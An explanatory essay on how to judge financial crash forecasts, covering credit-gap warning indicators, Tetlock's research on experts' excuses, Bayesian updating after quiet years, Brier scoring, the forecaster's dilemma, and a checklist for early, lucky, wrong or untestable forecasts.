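The second result implies that, at best, only about a third of the credit gap's warnings would be correct if crises began at a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, about 110 out of 1,000 periods would fall in the three years before a crisis. The credit gap would correctly flag at most 88 of them, but it would also flag about 187 of the 890 normal periods. Aldasoro and colleagues describe this result as about one false call for every five correct ones, which would be true only if normal periods were no more common than the periods before crises, and they are far more common.

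Some false alarms are just early. The credit gap often signals a crisis five to seven years ahead, and in Britain it did so at least four years before each of the last two crises. Others are harder to defend. Drehmann notes that Germany's gap was high around 2000 and no crisis followed, although its banks did come under strain.

A more recent test also gave mixed results. In June 2017 the gap was above 9 points in Canada, China and Hong Kong, but none of them had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years. The Chinese developer Evergrande defaulted four and a half years after that reading, but its default was not a banking crisis.

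An indicator's usefulness also depends on how close the crisis is. Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, judged indicators partly by whether they gave officials time to act, and singled out the credit gap and the ratio of debt payments to income. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the debt-payment ratio worked best shortly before a crisis and the credit gap further ahead. Property prices were most useful about two years ahead. They were almost useless in the final year, because their growth had usually slowed by then.

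### What lead time a forecaster can defend

Studies of share booms and credit booms reach different conclusions partly because they predict different events. People who bought shares with their own money can lose half of it without defaulting on a debt. A banking crisis usually requires many borrowers and their lenders to get into trouble together, which is much more likely after debt has grown quickly. This is why the fall in American house prices caused a banking crisis and the crash in internet shares did not.

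Traders also have a strong reason to act on any predictable fall in share prices, so easy profits from predicting one are unlikely to last. Because debt adjusts more slowly, fast debt growth can remain a useful warning even after everyone has seen the figures.

For an industry whose shares have doubled in two years and far outpaced the market, a forecaster can defend roughly even odds of a 40% fall within the next two years. For a country in either danger zone, a forecaster can defend a chance of about 40% that a banking crisis will begin within three years, but not a confident forecast of a crisis within one year, because the odds of that are only 13% or 14%.

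Kenneth Rogoff's estimate that one might foresee a crisis within five to ten years was therefore a little cautious, but a forecaster who narrows the window to three years should expect to be wrong more often than right. Baker's five-year wait was long by these standards but within the range of early signals from the credit gap. Jim Chanos's twelve-year wait in China was well outside that range.

These rates are for industries, stock markets and national banking systems, not single companies. The odds that a company such as OpenAI or CoreWeave will fail depend much more on its cash, its contracts and when its payments are due.

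## How to judge a crash forecast that missed its date

When a predicted crash fails to arrive on time, the forecaster often says that only the timing was off. Sometimes this is fair. Dean Baker warned about American house prices in 2002, and the wave of defaults he expected came in 2007. But a forecaster who was wrong about the crash itself can use the same excuse, and it may take years to tell the two cases apart.

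### The timing excuse

For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, then asked them about the ones that had failed. A typical expert had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience, according to Collins. For each question, the expert divided ten points among three outcomes. One question was whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

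Tetlock checked whether events that experts called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time, and how well the experts' probabilities separated events that happened from those that didn't. The experts barely beat someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, that they also overestimated the chance of change. This bias is relevant to crash forecasts because they predict change.

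Tetlock heard seven defences from experts whose forecasts had failed. One was that they were "right, but at the wrong time". Others were that the event had nearly happened, that an unlikely shock had got in the way, and that nobody can predict the future. In his earlier studies, published in 1998 and 1999, some experts had forecast in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. To defend the forecast, they later pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. The more confident experts had been, the more they used such defences, and those who relied on them heavily tended not to lower their confidence.

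Tetlock called experts who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who combine many small ideas "foxes". He compared how far each group revised its views with the revision required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. After a failed forecast, hedgehogs made 19% of the required revision and foxes 59%. If an expert's confidence should have fallen from 80% to 40%, a typical hedgehog would have stopped at about 72% and a typical fox at about 56%. After a successful forecast, hedgehogs made 80% of the required revision and foxes 60%.

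Tetlock also tried giving experts partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more near misses, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large credits closed the gap with the foxes. The hedgehogs were also reluctant to let their rivals use the same excuse. These were mostly political forecasts, so the percentages may not carry over to people who predict crashes. But many crash forecasts, unlike Tetlock's questions, have no fixed deadline, which makes the timing excuse easier to use in finance.

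Tetlock accepted that any of the defences could be valid in a particular case. The timing defence is legitimate if the original forecast left room for the delay. Three years without a crash do not disprove a forecast that gave a crash a one-in-five chance each year, but they do disprove one that promised a crash by the first Christmas. The defence is also legitimate if the forecaster said in advance what could postpone the event. Ravi Suria reportedly predicted in 2000 that Amazon would run out of cash unless it raised money or drastically cut its spending, and Amazon did both. If a forecaster first mentions refinancing after the date has passed, the forecast was still wrong.

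### What a quiet year is worth

If a forecaster puts the chance of a crash at *h* every year, the chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 20% a year, the chance of five years without a crash is 33%, so five such years are weak evidence against the forecast. At 60% a year, the chance of even three is only 6%, so they are much stronger evidence against it.

When Jim Chanos warned about Chinese property in 2010, he did not say how likely a crash was in any given year. If he had meant 20%, the chance of waiting at least twelve years would have been 7%. At 10%, it would have been 28%. His defenders can now choose the lower figure to make the delay less surprising, but if he had given that figure in 2010, readers would have taken his warning less seriously.

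Quiet years also help a reader choose between forecasters. Suppose one puts the hazard rate at 5% a year and another at 50%, and the reader thinks each equally likely to be right. Three quiet years have a chance of 0.95³, or 86%, on the first view and 0.5³, or 12.5%, on the second. The probability that the second forecaster is right is then

0.125 / (0.125 + 0.857) = 0.13

The table shows how this develops. The last column averages the two hazard rates, weighted by how likely each forecaster is to be right.

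| Quiet years so far | Chance that the 50% forecaster is right | Chance of a crash in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | 34% | 21% |
| 2 | 22% | 15% |
| 3 | 13% | 11% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% |

A more moderate crash forecast loses much less credibility when no crash comes. If the second forecaster had said 20% instead of 50%, the chance that they were right would still be 37% after three years without a crash and 30% after five.

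If a crash then comes, it does not necessarily vindicate the person who predicted it most loudly. The chance of four quiet years followed by a crash in the fifth is 3.1% if the yearly risk of a crash is 50%, 8.2% if it is 20%, and 4.1% if it is 5%. That sequence is therefore the best evidence for the moderate forecaster who put the risk at 20%, and slightly better evidence for the one who thought crashes rare than for the one who expected a crash almost at once.

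These calculations assume that the danger is the same every year, which is often untrue when a forecast depends on a debt's due date. Suppose a forecaster expects a company to default when a large loan falls due in 2027, and puts the chance of default at 5% in 2025, 10% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. A rival puts it at 3% each year. If we start by thinking that each is equally likely to be right, and no default happens in 2025, the forecaster's chance of being right falls only from 50% to 49%, so that year is almost no evidence against the forecast. A second year without a default lowers it to 48%, and a third lowers it to 32%. A forecast of this kind could apply to CoreWeave, which has large repayments due in 2027.

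If the company repays the loan out of income, the danger is gone and the forecast was wrong. If the lenders instead extend the loan to 2029, the danger remains and the forecast may still be valid, but the forecaster should have to state a new probability for 2029.

A quiet year can also make a crash more likely if borrowers use it to take on more debt, as American households did after 2002. The extra debt should count in the forecaster's favour only if the forecaster predicted it, because otherwise every quiet year could be treated as evidence of a bigger crash later.

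### Scoring forecasts that come with probabilities

Weather forecasters have long used the Brier score to grade probability forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Stated chance of a crash | Score if a crash comes | Score if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
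| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.90 | Less than 0.01 |

A failed 90% forecast thus costs about 20 times as much as a failed 20% forecast. If the true chance of a crash is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so honest forecasts score best on average. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call the property critically important because it encourages honest and careful forecasting.

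A proper score also discourages what FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), a post on a Financial Times blog, calls the "40 Per Cent Rule". A forecaster who gives a recession a 40% chance can claim to have warned of it if it comes, and to have thought it unlikely if it does not. According to the post, the economist Nouriel Roubini used the rule in October 2010 for a second American recession, which did not follow. If recessions come one time in ten, someone who always says 40% will average a penalty of 0.18, twice that of someone who always says 10%.

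You can score a forecast over dates by asking for the probability that the crash will have come by the end of each year, then averaging the Brier scores for those years. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate of 20% a year would give 20% for the end of the first year, 36% for the second, 49% for the third, 59% for the fourth and 67% for the fifth. Lerch and colleagues describe a continuous version that adds up the Brier scores over every possible threshold, here every possible date. The table gives the five-year averages for three forecasters.

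| What happens | 50% a year | 20% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in year two | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Crash in year four | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| No crash within five years | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

If the crash comes in year four, the forecaster who expected it soonest has the worst average score. The Bayesian comparison would put that forecaster just ahead of the 5% forecaster, because it uses only the probability each gave to a crash in year four. The average also includes how far off each was at the end of years one to three.

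If the crash has still not come, a reviewer can score the years that have ended, but the result will favour optimists. After three quiet years, the forecasters in the table would average 0.53, 0.14 and 0.01. It is fairer to work out what final score each could still get. The 20% forecaster will have the best score if the crash comes in year four. The 50% forecaster can no longer get the best score, so a reviewer can safely mark that forecast down before the outcome is known. A forecast about 2028 stays open until then, even if the same person's earlier deadlines have passed, as most of Ed Zitron's have.

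The Brier score is a poor way to judge people who say a crash is impossible. Over 20 years with one crash, someone who always said 0% would average 0.050, and someone who always said 5% would average 0.048. A logarithmic score separates them better. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty is infinite if a crash happens after the forecaster said 0%.

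A forecast without a date can also be tested. In July 2013 the economist Terry Burnham predicted that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, would drop to 5,000 before it topped 20,000. MathInvestor's *How accurate are market forecasters?* reports that the index passed 20,000 on 25 January 2017 and had not dropped below 14,700 since the forecast, so the forecast was wrong.

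The index stood at roughly 15,000 in July 2013. If its price had no tendency to rise or fall, the chance of reaching 5,000 before 20,000 would have been (20,000 − 15,000)/(20,000 − 5,000), or one in three. Share prices usually rise over time, so the real chance was lower. Burnham was wrong, but the result is only weak evidence against someone who had given the drop a 30% chance.

### Why people who called the crash get too much credit

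After a crash, journalists look for the people who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines about such people, including "Dr. Doom" from 2008 and "He told us so" from 2009. This habit rewards anyone who always predicts disaster. If the public pays attention only after disasters, a skilful forecaster will look worse than a reckless one. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

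The demonstration used 10,000 simulated outcomes, most of them between −2 and 2. Each outcome was the sum of a part knowable in advance and a larger part that was pure chance. A good forecaster predicted the knowable part. A second forecaster always predicted the long-run average of zero. A third, the "extremist," knew as much as the good forecaster but added 2.5 to every prediction.

| Average error | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
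|---|---|---|
| Good forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The forecaster who made extreme predictions was by far the worst overall but the best when outcomes were extreme. The good forecaster had made no mistake in those cases, because extreme outcomes usually result from a large element of chance, which nobody could have predicted.

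Comparing forecasts only after a recession can favour the worse model. Lerch and colleagues compared models that predicted American economic growth each quarter from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, a model that allowed for changes in the economy's behaviour over time clearly beat a simpler one. But in quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total, the simpler model was slightly better at forecasting one quarter ahead and clearly better at four.

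The effect depends on how predictable the outcome is. When much of the outcome is knowable, the good forecaster does better even in extreme cases. Crashes are hard to predict, so the bias should be strong for them.

Suppose 20 out of 100 forecasters predict a crash every year. The other 80 study the evidence, and one in ten of them foresees a typical crash. After the crash, 28 forecasters can say they predicted it, but 20 of them would have predicted one in any other year too.

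Someone assessing a forecaster who predicts crashes should list every time that person predicted one, not just the famous predictions, before looking at what followed. Studies of booms should likewise list every boom before looking at what came after.

### Economists who called the extremes

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang looked for this effect among professional forecasters. They used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 in the Wall Street Journal's regular survey, in which roughly 50 economists predict inflation, interest rates and other figures. According to the Boston Globe, as quoted by FT Alphaville, they counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. They then compared each economist's record on extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy.

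The economists who were better at calling extreme events were worse forecasters overall. Denrell said in an interview (*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, 2013) that the economist who had called the most extreme events, six, was the least accurate of all. That economist's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. The most accurate economists stayed closest to the conventional view.

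Sung Won Sohn made the most accurate forecast in the last round of the data. He correctly predicted high inflation when most economists expected low inflation. He said he got the idea from visiting a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang derive the same result from a formal model and report that two laboratory experiments agree with it. They argue that because extreme outcomes are rare, someone who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one, while someone who overreacts to a single signal will do so often. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that "forecasters of the year" awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

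The survey is good evidence that one spectacular success should not impress anybody much, but it doesn't show that every bold forecaster is bad. It covered only three years, none of which included a financial crisis. The economists had to give single figures, so one who thought there was a 25% chance of very high inflation couldn't say so. Denrell claims more than the data support when he says that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all". A forecaster who rarely makes bold calls and gets most of them right has a different record from one who makes them constantly.

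FT Alphaville partly defends the bears. It argues that Roubini's 2006 speech to the International Monetary Fund was valuable because it explained how a housing collapse could spread through the financial system, and that it would have been useful even if he had been wrong about how bad the recession would be. Such reasoning makes a bear's arguments worth reading, but it does little to make the bear's next predicted date more credible.

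### The investor's test

Investors need to know something more practical. Would someone who sold on the day of the warning have been better off than someone who held on through the crash? Let *P*₀ be the price on the day of the warning and *P*₁ the price after the crash, *T* years later. The asset pays income *D* in between, after running costs, and cash earns *r* a year. Any other carrying costs are *C*. The warning passes the test if

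*P*₀(1 + *r*)ᵀ − *C* > *P*₁ + *D*

Baker warned about house prices in August 2002. A house that cost $200,000 then would have cost about $214,000 at the market's low in early 2012, so even the crash did not return the price to its 2002 level. An owner who sold also had to rent somewhere to live. If renting cost $5,000 a year more than the taxes and repairs the owner no longer paid, the extra cost over nine and a half years was $47,500. To finish ahead, the seller had to turn the $200,000 into more than $261,500, a return of about 2.9% a year. Short-term government debt paid less than that for most of the period, and at 2% a year the seller would have finished about $20,000 behind. A seller who bought a ten-year government bond in 2002, when it paid roughly 4%, would have finished ahead.

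Suria's report on Amazon's bonds came out in June 2000. By autumn 2001 the shares had fallen more than 80% further, and they had paid no dividends. An investor who sold $100 of shares at the close on the day of the report and earned 5% interest on the proceeds would have had about $106 fifteen months later, when the shares were worth less than $20.

Baker was right about the defaults, but his warning was worth little to a homeowner who sold and kept the money in short-term debt. Amazon never ran out of cash, but Suria's warning could have saved shareholders most of their money. The price test measures the value of acting on a forecast, so it can't replace checking whether the forecast was true. The result can also depend on whether the test counts interest and dividends. Alan Greenspan's 1996 speech fails on share prices alone but passes when they are included.

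The test favors bears because it uses the lowest price after the crash, and hardly anyone buys back on that day. Someone who sold Amazon in June 2000 and never bought it again missed one of the largest gains in the history of the American market. For short sellers, *C* also includes borrowing fees. The formula leaves out the highest price before the crash, and a rise to that price could have ruined someone who shorted Evergrande in 2012.

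### A checklist

1. Write down the event, the date and the probability as the forecaster first gave them. If no outcome by any date could count against the forecast, it is untestable.
2. Check whether the event happened, and when. If the forecaster has moved the date, treat the new date as a new forecast and keep the old one on the record.
3. Check the reasons separately. If the event came about for reasons that the forecaster had not given, or had ruled out, the forecaster was lucky.
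4. If the event came late, work out how likely such a delay was on the forecaster's original terms. If it was reasonably likely, or if something the forecaster had named in advance caused it, the forecaster was early. Otherwise the date was wrong, even if the rest was right.
5. Count the same person's other forecasts of this kind, especially the failures.

The table applies this to forecasts of both sorts. Some of the examples are hypothetical.

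| Verdict | Bearish example | Bullish example |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Baker on house prices in 2002, although he was wrong to expect the turn "in the months ahead" | An investor who said in December 1999 that Amazon would dominate online shopping, and waited about ten years for the shares to regain their peak |
| Lucky | Someone who said in 2024 that OpenAI would fail because its models could not improve, if it fails in 2027 because it overspent | Someone who bought Evergrande in 2012 because its finances looked sound, and sold in 2017 after government easing had revived the market |
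| Wrong | Howard Lutnick's forecast that a regional bank would fail every weekend in 2025 and 2026 | Eisuke Sakakibara's forecast in February 1999 that the problems of Japan's banks would be over within weeks |
| Untestable | Chanos on Chinese property, with no limit on the wait | "Shares always recover in the end", with no limit on the wait |

Bulls also make the excuse that they were right but early when they say after a crash that prices will come back, and they should have to say by when. The Nasdaq took about 15 years to regain its March 2000 peak. Someone who had borrowed to buy at that peak, or who needed the money within ten years, got no benefit from the recovery.

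Bulls escape blame in quiet years for the same reason that bears escape it after a crash. Each quiet year seems to confirm there was nothing to worry about, but even at a hazard rate of 20% a year, a quiet year is four times as likely as a crash. A fair reviewer would ask bulls for their own hazard rate. Suppose a bull says 1% a year, a bear says 20%, and a reader initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. After one quiet year, the chance that the bull is right rises from 50% to 55%. If a crash comes in the second year, it falls to 6%.
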